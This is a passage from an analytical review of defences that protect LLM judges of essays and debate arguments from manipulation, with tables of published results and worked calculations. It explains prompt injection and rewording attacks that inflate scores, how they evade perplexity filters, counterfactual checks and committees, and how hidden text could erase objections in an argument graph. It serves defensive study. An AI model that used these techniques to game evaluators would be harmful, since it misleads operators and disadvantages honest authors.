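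These results don't include false alarm rates, which matter because a filter that flagged everything would have an evasion rate of zero. Combining three checks also adds up their false alarms.

### Altering the text

An operator can also change every text slightly to try to break any attack it contains. Retokenisation splits words into different tokens, so a judge that normally reads "traffic" as one token might receive "tra" and "ffic". An attack phrase found by search may then stop working, because it may depend on its exact tokens. But the judge also has to read honest text in this unfamiliar form.

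Paraphrasing goes further by having another model rewrite the text. Kaneko tried this against the rewording attack on scientific papers. Paraphrasing the attacked abstract again removed part of the gain in score. Kaneko also left the abstract alone and paraphrased one to ten other paragraphs. Scores fell gradually as more paragraphs were paraphrased, but by less than when the abstract was paraphrased.

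This second result is harder to interpret because the attacker's wording was still in place. The changes may have disrupted the context the attack relied on, or paraphrasing may lower any paper's score. Paraphrasing unattacked papers in the same way would have distinguished between these explanations.

Raina and colleagues reject paraphrasing as a defence for judges because a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can still change fluency and style, which the judge is supposed to assess. Paraphrasing may make a clumsy essay fluent or an elegant one bland, so the judge would partly be marking the paraphrasing model's prose. They make the same objection to SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model on several altered copies of a text and combines the outputs.

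The objection is weaker for cogency, which shouldn't depend on style. An operator could take the cogency score from a paraphrase and the effectiveness score from the original. This would work only if the paraphrase preserved every premise, and even changing "some towns" to "towns" could alter an argument's logic. The paraphrasing model might also follow instructions injected into the text.

### Protection against cost to honest authors

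Li and colleagues tested the eight defences on machine translation, in six directions between English and Chinese, German or Yoruba. "Honest use kept" is the share of clean texts that a filter accepts or, for the other defences, how well the defence preserves the judge's scores for clean texts. The combined risk gives equal weight to the remaining attack success and the honest use lost. The first row, with no defence, is calculated from their figures.

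| Defence | Attacks still succeeding (%) | Honest use kept (%) | Combined risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 100 | 29.9 |
| Perplexity | 27.7 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Perplexity in windows | 21.7 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| Asking a language model to detect attacks | 27.3 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| Retokenisation | 16.8 | 29.7 | 43.6 |
| Markers around the judged text | 61.1 | 93.4 | 33.9 |
| Repeating the task after the text | 63.8 | 92.2 | 35.8 |
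| Added warning in the instructions | 61.8 | 93.0 | 34.4 |
| StruQ formatting | 59.8 | 84.1 | 37.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the language-model detector offers the best balance, but by their own measure, having no defence does slightly better than any of the eight defences. This result depends on weighting false alarms and missed attacks equally. A school where very few pupils cheat would care more about wrongly rejected essays, while the organisers of a benchmark might accept more false alarms because every entrant has a reason to attack.

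The perplexity filters may be even harder to use on arguments. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of both the submitted translation and a reference translation. An essay has no reference, so an operator would have to set the threshold from earlier essays, which may come from different kinds of writers.

### Unusual writers

Perplexity measures how closely a text matches what a language model expects, so a detector that relies on it can flag unusual writing as manipulation. Grammatical mistakes and regional dialect make a text less probable. A learner who relies on short, familiar sentences may produce very probable text, which Maloyan and Namiot's lower limit on perplexity is meant to catch.

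None of these experiments compared false alarm rates for native and non-native writers, but the translation results are a reason to do so. The share of clean translations that the perplexity filter accepted had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across the six translation directions. Yoruba is rare in most training data, so a model might assign low probability to ordinary Yoruba sentences, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm that this caused the variation.

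Before using a filter, an operator should measure false alarms on past essays from its own writers, separately for each group of writers. A flag does much less harm if it sends the essay to a person than if it automatically lowers the grade. At a conference that hides its own instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews, a good detector would flag every submission.

### Changing the judge's instructions

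Li and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the judge's prompt matters. Their prompt templates differ in whether they give the judge a role, list criteria, ask for an explanation, or tell the judge to write its own answer first. The table shows how often the judge failed to prefer the reference translation when the other translation contained a fake completion, which is injected text that makes the task look already finished.

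| Judge | Basic template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Optimised template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 1.7 |

The Arena-Hard template was perfect on Llama but nearly useless on Mistral. Li and colleagues built the optimised template from the Arena-Hard one by changing one component at a time and keeping the changes that reduced errors. They report that the optimised template consistently outperforms the others. In these results it did so on Qwen and Mistral, but on OpenChat, the model they used for the optimisation, it did worse than all three other templates. They optimised it only on Chinese–English translation, which may be why the benefit did not carry over to the other languages. An operator therefore needs to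 test a template on the judge and the kind of text it will be used with.

In the optimised template, the judge writes its own translation of the sentence before comparing the candidates. A judge in an essay contest could similarly write its own argument first, but a good essay might make a completely different argument.

A more direct approach is to warn the judge about manipulation. *Can You Trick the Grader?* told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion and grade solutions on their quality. On one set of mathematics questions, the warning reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to the judge's identity or to reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the bias, because the judge often included the persuasive language in its reasoning.

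The paper concludes that prompting can't effectively mitigate persuasion, but this test is too small to settle the question. Without a warning, the identity and reciprocity appeals raised this judge's average score by only about 0.02 points, or around two points in total over 100 solutions, which could easily be noise.

Warning the judge against persuasion in general makes little sense when it is scoring arguments, because an argument's quality depends partly on how well it persuades. A better warning would tell the judge not to raise the cogency score for praise of the judge, claims about the author's effort or unverified endorsements.

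### Training the judge to resist

In adversarial training, developers add attacked texts to a model's training data and label them with the correct verdicts. Raina and colleagues preferred detection because retraining is expensive and can make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. Retraining also requires access to the model's weights, so an operator who uses a judge through an API usually has to rely on the provider to do it.

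Zhao and colleagues found that judges accepted nearly empty answers as correct, so they trained new judges on answers cut off near the beginning and labelled as wrong. The new judges resisted the empty answers and kept their accuracy on ordinary ones. This shows that training can fix a known weakness, but not that it protects against other attacks.

Training a model specifically to judge is not enough by itself to protect it from attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time on models trained as judges and 75.6% of the time on general-purpose models. The average quality-adjusted rise in score was about twice as large for the specialised judges (0.277 against 0.133). Attacks succeeded least often on the specialised model JudgeLM-13B (62.3%), but the success rate of individual attacks on it ranged from 27% to 96%.

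The weak result for StruQ in the earlier table does not count against training either, because Li and colleagues used only StruQ's formatting and a filter for its reserved markers. The original method also trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data.

For arguments, the hard part would be getting accurate labels. Blind human ratings of original and reworded arguments could supply them. The judge would then learn to keep the cogency score the same when only the style changes, and to raise the effectiveness score only as much as human raters do.

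### Judging an answer against a false reference

In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) propose judging an answer twice, first against the correct reference answer and then against a deliberately false one, such as "Penguin" as the name of a singer's backing group. An honest correct answer should pass the first test and fail the second. If an answer passes both, the verdict probably doesn't depend on the reference answer, and the system reports an attack.

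The method targets what Liu and colleagues call blind attacks. If $q$ is the question, $\hat{a}$ the submitted answer and $a$ the true answer, an attack is blind when

$$\text{verdict} \perp a \mid q, \hat{a}$$

meaning that once the question and the submission are fixed, changing the true answer makes no difference to the verdict.

They drew 600 questions from six datasets and wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack for each. The attack only reworded the question.

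| Judge | Attacks accepted, one test | Attacks accepted, both tests | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 371 | 127 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 375 |

The second test worked very well on the strongest judges. Weaker judges often failed to treat the false answer as true, or didn't recognise the submission as a reworded question. With Llama, the system flagged well over half of the correct answers as attacks.

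The near-total success of the attack in the first test may be due more to the prompt than to the judges. The prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt repeated this rule and added that paraphrased questions count, so it was partly a detector for the only attack in the experiment. The method should also catch a hidden command to accept the answer, but Liu and colleagues did not test this here because modern models had resisted such commands in their early tests.

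An argument has no answer key to falsify, so an operator could instead change something else that ought to affect the score, such as the question. The free-bus argument should score badly as an answer to whether schools should require uniforms. Suppose it scores 3 on the right question and 1 on the wrong one. If it contains a command to award a 5 and the judge follows it 40% of the time, the expected scores become 3.8 and 2.6, and the 2.6 would be noticeably high for an irrelevant argument.

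The false question would be much less useful for detecting rewording. If better phrasing adds half a point to both scores, they become 3.5 and 1.5. The argument still scores much lower on the false question, so there is no sign that the judge has ignored the content.

Another option is to score the argument again with the scale reversed, so that 1 is the best mark. The two scores for an honest argument should add up to about 6, whereas a judge that always obeys a command to print 5 will produce a total of 10. An attacker could avoid detection by asking for the best mark instead of a number. Both ideas would need testing on real arguments, especially because a judge that handles the changed question or scale badly would cause false alarms, as Llama did.

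### Ignoring text from outsiders

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, base their defence on the source of a text. They studied models that return only a probability, a choice or a score, and tried to change correct decisions by adding comments from outsiders. The comments only reinterpreted what was already there, for example by suggesting a looser reading of the question's criterion, and added no facts or commands. They changed 75 of 216 correct decisions by Jev, the main model in the study.

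The Provenance Gate defence queries the model again without the comments from unauthorised sources and uses that decision. Those comments therefore cannot change the output, however they are worded, provided that the source labels are correct and the model answers consistently. The gate blocked all 75 attacks and needs at most one extra query.

One task was to rate how positive a review is while outsiders commented on it, so the defence covers comments about a judged text. It can't protect against manipulation by the text's author, because removing the author's words would leave nothing to judge. In an essay contest, it could stop public comments or an author's covering note from affecting the score. Wang and colleagues suggest using the gate with language-model judges but did not test this.

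The gate also blocks comments that point out real mistakes. This would be a serious loss when judging arguments, because an outsider's objection can expose a false premise. Wang and colleagues recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer, who can decide whether they should count.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used attacks that were not designed to beat the defence. Li and colleagues say they did not test attackers who know which defence is in use. An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can add a perplexity limit to the search, as Kaneko did. An attacker who expects a second test with a false reference could write a command that applies only when the reference looks plausible.

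Wang and colleagues measured how well attacks can adapt to defences. They first replayed attacks that had worked on the undefended model, then reran the attack search with each defence in place. The second column shows how much the number of successful attacks fell compared with an undefended run.

| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in successes after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about the comments | 55% | 30% |
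| Markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
| A marker in place of every space | 49% | 24% |
| Repeating the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Sending uncertain decisions to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Discarding comments that reinterpret the criterion | 65% | 62% |

Most of the defences lost about half their effect in the adaptive runs. These runs used only about 60 items per defence, so the small differences between the prompt defences may be due to chance, but the overall drop is clear. Discarding comments that reinterpret the criterion held up best, although most of the attacks that beat it used another kind of persuasion instead.

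Keeping a defence secret helps less if the attacker can see the scores. Li and colleagues did not know what protections Alibaba's commercial judge used, but they could vary the length of the suffix on one flawed answer and see how the scores changed. The overall score from the service's "Plus" version fell to about 1 at some lengths and reached about 8 at 2,000 characters. An attacker needs only one length that works, although this was a single case.

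Limiting feedback can make it much harder to find an attack by trial and error. Wang and colleagues' successful attacks took 14 queries on average, and Kaneko's search used 2,048 reviews per paper. A student who submits once and sees one grade can't search this way unless they can run the judge and its filters at home.

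## Comparisons, committees and argument graphs as defences

An operator can also change how a judge's verdicts become a ranking. The operator can have the judge compare texts in pairs, have several models vote, or use a model only to identify which arguments contradict each other and a formula to rank them. Each method makes some attacks harder but leaves others as easy as before.

### Pairs or scores

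Pairwise comparison held up well against the searched phrases of Raina and colleagues, but not against the handmade commands that Yin and colleagues tested.

Judging answers in pairs may even make rewording more effective. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

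| Judge | Absolute scores (1 to 7) | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Position bias can't explain the gap, because the judges saw each pair in both orders. Larger models did no better than small ones.

A flip rate of 35% is enough to move a weak text a long way. If a text wins a share $w$ of its comparisons and the rewrite flips a share $f$ of its losses, its new win share is

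$$w' = w + f(1-w)$$

A text that wins 20% of its comparisons would win 48% with $f = 0.35$, but only 27% with $f = 0.09$. The weakest texts gain most because they have the most losses to flip. Consistent with this, when Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking and much less in the ranking by scores.

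Some of the 35% may be deserved, because the experiment has no plain rewrite as a control and a clearer answer might be a better one even with the same facts. A second test avoids this problem with 400 prompts whose formatting rules a program can check. The judge only had to say which response followed the rules better. Making a rule-breaking response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when the response broke only one or two of its three rules. It hardly changed the accuracy of scoring.

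Absolute scores may look more robust than they are because they are coarse. When two responses followed the rules equally well, so that a tie was correct, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A contest with one prize has to break ties, however, and if it uses the judge's underlying probabilities to do so, small effects of style could again influence the result.

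Scores that resist manipulation can still be wrong. In the leaderboard test, absolute scoring produced a stable ranking, but it put GPT-4 among the bottom three of six chatbots, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

Maloyan and Namiot recommend comparison because, they say, their attacks changed verdicts less often than they manipulated scores. Their figures don't really support the recommendation, because every changed verdict also counts as a success in their measure. The success rate therefore can't be lower than the rate of changed verdicts on the same attempts.

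I expect individual scoring to be safer against some attacks and comparison to be safer against others. A phrase found by automated search can raise the score of a text judged alone, but it looks like nonsense beside a clean text. Comparison is more vulnerable to an assertive tone, which can decide between two texts that are otherwise about equal but has little effect on an individual score.

An operator could therefore rank texts in both formats and have a person review any text whose two ranks differ widely. This check would miss a command that works in both formats, and it would sometimes flag honest texts.

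Putting three or more texts in one prompt adds another weakness. Tripathi and colleagues gave Llama 3 models three responses, replaced one of them, and found that the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Someone allowed to submit two essays might be able to use one as a decoy for the other. (The test has no measure of how often the order would reverse if nothing changed, so the true effect is probably smaller.)

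### Committees of judges

A committee has several models judge the same text. Committees usually decide comparisons by majority vote. For scores, the median is safer than the mean. Suppose seven judges would each give an argument a 3, but an attack gets two of them to give it a 5. The mean rises to 3.57, enough to overtake close rivals, but the median stays at 3 unless the attack moves at least four judges.

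Maloyan and Namiot tested committees of three, five and seven models against their four injections. The injections succeeded less often against mixed committees than against committees of similar models, and less often as committees grew. Success rates were between 10% and 19% against seven mixed models, the best result of any defence in the paper.

This result is hard to interpret because the paper names only five judge models. A committee of seven different models needs at least two more, and the paper doesn't identify them or report how often the attacks succeeded on each of them. Two of the five named models also belong to the same family, Gemma 3.

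The usual comparison also overstates the committee's benefit. Maloyan's thesis compares the committee's 19.3% attack success rate with the 73.8% for Gemma 3 4B alone, the most vulnerable judge. Replacing Gemma with Claude 3 Opus, without a committee, would have cut the rate to 42.9%, which is more than half of the improvement.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what voting can and can't do. If an attack fools each of seven judges independently with probability $p$, it fools a majority with probability

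$$P_7(p) = \sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}$$

At $p = 0.35$ this is 20%. At $p = 0.5$ it is 50%, the same as for one judge, and at $p = 0.59$ it is 69%, which is worse than one judge. This is the Condorcet jury theorem applied to attacks. Maloyan uses the theorem to justify committees and notes that it requires independent errors and members who are right more than half the time.

For an attack built on one model, the natural value for $p$ is its transfer rate to the others. Maloyan and Namiot measured transfer from open models to other open models and to the two proprietary ones. The last two columns below show the formula's results for those rates.

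| Attack | Five judges, reported | Seven judges, reported | Seven judges, calculated from transfer to proprietary models | Seven judges, calculated from transfer to open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.7% | 12.4% | 11% | 76% |
| Rare words, then command | 15.3% | 10.2% | 5% | 51% |
| Three-part injection | 22.5% | 15.8% | 16% | 73% |
| Automated search | 26.8% | 19.3% | 20% | 68% |

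For three of the four attacks, the reported rates are within two points of those expected from seven independent judges as resistant as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The match may be a coincidence, since the paper names only those two proprietary models. The calculation does show that a committee of open models could have been much easier to fool than any committee the paper reports.

The five-judge result raises a similar question. Automated search fooled the five named models 58.6% of the time on average, or 2.93 judges out of five per attempt. With that average, a majority is fooled least often if every attempt fools either exactly two judges or all five. Even then, 31% of attempts would fool a majority, but the reported rate for the committee is 26.8%. So if the committee consisted of these five models and decided by majority vote, the attacks must have worked less well on its members than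 on the same models tested alone. One plausible reason is that the search tuned each attack to a single judge. An attacker who can query the whole committee could tune the attack to all of them, and the paper gives no separate result for that.

The committees also required at least 60% of members to agree, which means five votes with seven judges. At $p = 0.35$, five or more independent judges would fall for the attack only 6% of the time, but another 41% of the time the vote would split four to three, leaving no decision. That is a good outcome if a person then reads the text. The paper doesn't report what happened to undecided cases, or how often the rule left honest texts without a verdict.

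### Errors that judges share

The calculation assumes independence, and real judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* is a fair description of what one study found. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

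$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation. For nine judges it gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation would never raise it above $1/\bar{\rho}$, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure, with ten open-weight judges worth 3.51 independent ones. It also found that the usual kinds of variety (differences in model family, prompt style or training seed) did not eliminate the shared errors, so choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence.

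Both papers measured ordinary errors, and errors under attack could be more or less correlated than these. As a rough illustration, suppose that with probability 0.391 all seven judges react to an attack identically, and otherwise they react independently. An attack that fools each judge 35% of the time would then fool the majority 26% of the time, compared with 20% if the judges were always independent, so the committee would lose about two-fifths of its benefit.

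Cost is the other limit. Comparing 100 essays takes 9,900 prompts with one judge and 69,300 with seven. An operator with that budget might do better to compare only a sample of the pairs and pay people to read the essays ranked near the top.

### Ranking arguments by their usefulness for another task

Another approach is to evaluate arguments through proxy tasks instead of asking a model for an opinion on their quality. *Ranking Over Scoring* (De la Iglesia, Goenaga and colleagues, 2024) does this with machine-written medical arguments. A model is given an argument and has to solve a related medical problem, and arguments are ranked by how well they support the solution. The evaluators were also robust to text that contained no argument, which the paper treats as one kind of adversarial attack.

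That test is useful because a judge that rewards medical-sounding filler would fail it, but filler is a weak attack. A stronger attack would state the right answer confidently and give a bad reason for it, which might help with the task as much as a good argument would. Proxy tasks also need a correct answer, so they don't work for questions that have none, such as whether buses should be free.

### GRASP

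*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed alternative for debates. The judge reads two arguments at a time and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first contradicts or undermines the second. It never rates the arguments themselves. A fixed formula turns these numbers into a ranking, so anyone can check which objections lowered an argument's score.

Let $W_{ij}$ be the strength of argument $i$'s objection to argument $j$. An argument also has defenders, which object to its objectors. The paper's default measure of how strongly $k$ defends $j$ is

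$$D_{kj} = \sum_i W_{ki}W_{ij}$$

Every argument starts with a score $s$ of 1. At each step, the method works out two totals for argument $j$, one for the objections to it and one for its defences:

$$O_j = \sum_i s_i W_{ij}, \qquad F_j = \sum_k s_k D_{kj}$$

These give the argument a new value,

$$v_j = \frac{1+\beta F_j}{1+\alpha O_j}$$

and the method moves the score most or all of the way towards it:

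$$s_j \leftarrow s_j + \gamma\,(v_j - s_j)$$

Objections in the denominator lower a score, and defences in the numerator raise it. Both count for more when they come from high-scoring arguments. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of objections and defences, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

The paper works through a graph of four arguments with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and full steps. With invented content about buses, it could look like this:

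- $a_1$: The city should make its buses free.
- $a_2$: The national grant for free buses may not be renewed. (Objects to $a_4$, strength 0.3.)
- $a_3$: Free buses would force the city to cut other services. (Objects to $a_1$, strength 1.)
- $a_4$: A national grant would cover the whole cost. (Objects to $a_3$, strength 1.)

Argument $a_2$ has no objections, so it keeps its score of 1. The score of $a_4$ is $1/(1+0.3) = 0.77$. Next, $a_3$ has one objection, $a_4$, and a weak defence, $a_2$, so its score is $(1+0.5\times0.3)/(1+0.77) = 0.65$. Finally, $a_1$ has $a_3$ as an objection and $a_4$ as a defence, so its score is $(1+0.5\times0.77)/(1+0.65) = 0.84$. From highest to lowest score, the order is $a_2$, $a_1$, $a_4$, $a_3$.

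Here one can calculate the scores one after another. In a real debate, two arguments often object to each other, so each score depends on the other and the method has to repeat the step until the scores settle. Misra and colleagues prove that they do settle if

$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{4\lVert W\rVert_1}, \qquad \beta \le \frac{1}{4\lVert D\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the largest total of objections that any one argument receives, and $\lVert D\rVert_1$ is the same for defences. Under these conditions, any two sets of scores between 0 and 2 end up at least a quarter closer together after each full step. There can then be only one final set of scores, and the method reaches it from any starting point in that range.

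The experiments were well outside these limits. One argument in the paper's case study received ten objections with an average strength of 0.685, so the theorem requires $\alpha$ below 0.04, but the experiments used $\alpha = 1$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in a separate test the method converged on all the small artificial graphs. An operator running a large debate should still check convergence instead of relying on the proof.

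### Agreement between judges

Misra and colleagues tested the method on 7,000 machine-written arguments about 50 debate motions. In one setting, each motion had a pool of 40 independent arguments. In the other, a model debated itself for ten turns and produced 20 arguments. Six judge models ranked the arguments in each debate directly, and also supplied the objection strengths for GRASP. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The table gives the average $\tau$ over pairs of judges.

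| Method | $\tau$, pool | $\tau$, debate | Overlap of top three, pool | Overlap of top three, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 | 0.385 | 0.410 |
| Direct ranking, with a definition of the goal | 0.393 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.251 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 | 0.509 | 0.487 |

Two judges put a pair of arguments in the same order about 66% of the time when they ranked the arguments directly and 81% of the time with GRASP. One argument, about requiring warrants for police searches, ranged from 5th to 20th in the direct rankings. With GRASP, five judges ranked it first and the sixth ranked it second. Agreement about the top three improved much less, which matters if only the best arguments are rewarded.

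It's not clear how much of the improvement comes from GRASP's formula. A direct ranking is a single answer to a long prompt, while GRASP combines 380 answers for 20 arguments or 1,560 for 40. Combining many noisy answers tends to produce a steadier result, whatever the question is. The paper doesn't include the fairer comparison of asking the same judges which argument in every pair was better and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their answers.

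Sorting the arguments by the total strength of objections to each one would also have given nearly the same order as GRASP, whose ranking had a correlation of about −0.96 with that total. The formula's treatment of defences matters more in small graphs built to test it. In those graphs, GRASP broke 0.3% of the ordering rules derived from its definition of a well-defended argument, compared with 7.1% with defences switched off.

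The objection scores are reasonably good. Misra and colleagues checked them on 152 points from a debating website where an editor had paired each point with a written counterpoint. The judges gave the paired counterpoints an average strength of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for all other arguments on the page. The paired counterpoint scored highest for only 23% of the points, though it was in the top five for 67%.

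### Formal strength and persuasiveness

GRASP doesn't measure how persuasive an argument is, as Misra and colleagues state. They used it to predict which side people had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates, and it was right 49.3% of the time. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, scored the objections in this test, so poor scores could explain part of the failure. But the simpler graph methods they tried were also right about 50% of the time, and there is no obvious reason why the side with the best-defended arguments should always persuade an audience.

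*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* separates the two qualities in another way. Its platform, PERSUASIO, makes debaters follow the rules of a formal theory of persuasion dialogue, which let them make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, concede a point or withdraw a claim. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. A debate with no winner after 40 turns is a draw.

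Thirteen students and nine set-ups of three language models held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were ranked once by formal results and once by how persuasive crowdworkers found excerpts from their debates when comparing them. The models took the top nine places for persuasiveness. A student came first by formal results, and the two set-ups that crowdworkers had found most persuasive came 13th and 14th.

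The contrast is real but smaller than the paper suggests. Humans took six of the top ten places in the formal ranking according to the paper's text, but five according to its table. Humans also took all of the bottom eight places, and the models' average place was 8, compared with 14 for the students. So the models did worse than their persuasiveness would predict, but still better than the typical student. The paper has no significance tests, and the Mistral set-ups, which did well in the formal ranking, never debated a human.

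The formal result also depends on debaters admitting defeat. Each language model decides for itself whether it has lost, and the paper acknowledges that some models may concede too easily or resist too much. A debater could therefore manipulate this ranking without an injection, since refusing to concede would secure at least a draw every time, however weak its position.

Neither system therefore replaces a judge of overall quality. The readers' ranking would suit a contest for the most persuasive speech. A panel that wants to know which objections remain unanswered could use GRASP, as long as authors can't tamper with the graph.

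### Manipulating an argument graph

Misra and colleagues did not test GRASP against manipulation. A polished style may have less influence when the judge looks only for contradictions, but the judge still reads text that the debaters wrote. In a debate with 20 arguments, each argument appears in 38 prompts, 19 times as the possible objection and 19 times as the target. An attacker could inject text into an argument telling the judge that nothing contradicts that argument.

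The four-argument graph shows how much this can matter. The first column below repeats the paper's scores, and the other two are new calculations with the same settings. In one, text hidden in $a_3$ makes the judge score $a_4$'s objection as 0. In the other, nothing is injected, but an ally of $a_1$ adds a fifth argument, $a_5$, saying that the city has a budget surplus. This argument objects to $a_3$ with strength 1, and nobody answers it.

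| Argument | Original | Objection to $a_3$ erased | Ally's objection added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, free buses | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.50 (last) | 1.33 (1st) |
| $a_2$, grant may end | 1.00 (1st) | 1.00 (joint 1st) | 1.00 (joint 2nd) |
| $a_3$, cuts to services | 0.65 (last) | 1.00 (joint 1st) | 0.42 (last) |
| $a_4$, grant covers cost | 0.77 (3rd) | 0.77 (3rd) | 0.77 (4th) |
| $a_5$, budget surplus | – | – | 1.00 (joint 2nd) |

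Erasing one objection moves $a_3$ from last place to joint first. This also lets $a_3$'s author damage a rival without changing the rival's text, because $a_1$ drops from second place to last when it loses its only defence and faces a stronger objector.

The ally's method needs no hidden text and may not break a rule, since debaters are supposed to answer objections. But the formula doesn't account for whether the city really has a surplus. It also counts objectors separately, so five allies making the same point in different words would raise $a_1$ to 3.32. If the objectors have equal scores, four objections of strength 0.25 count as much as one of strength 1, so an author can make up for weak objections by adding more of them.

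The other side can do the same. If whoever wrote $a_3$ adds an unanswered objection to $a_5$, the score of $a_1$ falls from 1.33 to 0.95 and $a_1$ loses first place. The side that speaks last has an advantage. An organiser should probably give both sides the same number of arguments and merge near-duplicates before building the graph.

An argument's author can also benefit by making a claim that nobody has reason to contradict. One of the paper's examples, an argument for giving young voters more weight, explains that blockchain voting systems could handle the different weights but gives no reason to want the policy. The judges found little in the other 39 arguments that undermined it, and GRASP ranked it between first and third with all six judges. When the same judges ranked the arguments directly, they put it between 17th and 39th.

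The results for four arguments may not carry over to a crowded debate. Suppose that 20 arguments all object to one another with strength 0.3, under the paper's main settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Every argument then scores 3.12, because 18 other arguments object to each of its objectors, and those objections all count as defences. If one author erases all the objections to their own argument, its defences disappear too. That argument then scores exactly 1 and comes last, while the other 19 score 2.94.

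A graph this uniform is artificial. In the paper's debates, arguments with fewer objections usually ranked higher, so an injection that erased objections would probably have helped its author. But the same attack can move an argument to the top of one graph and the bottom of another, so an operator would have to test the attack on debates of the size and density they expect.
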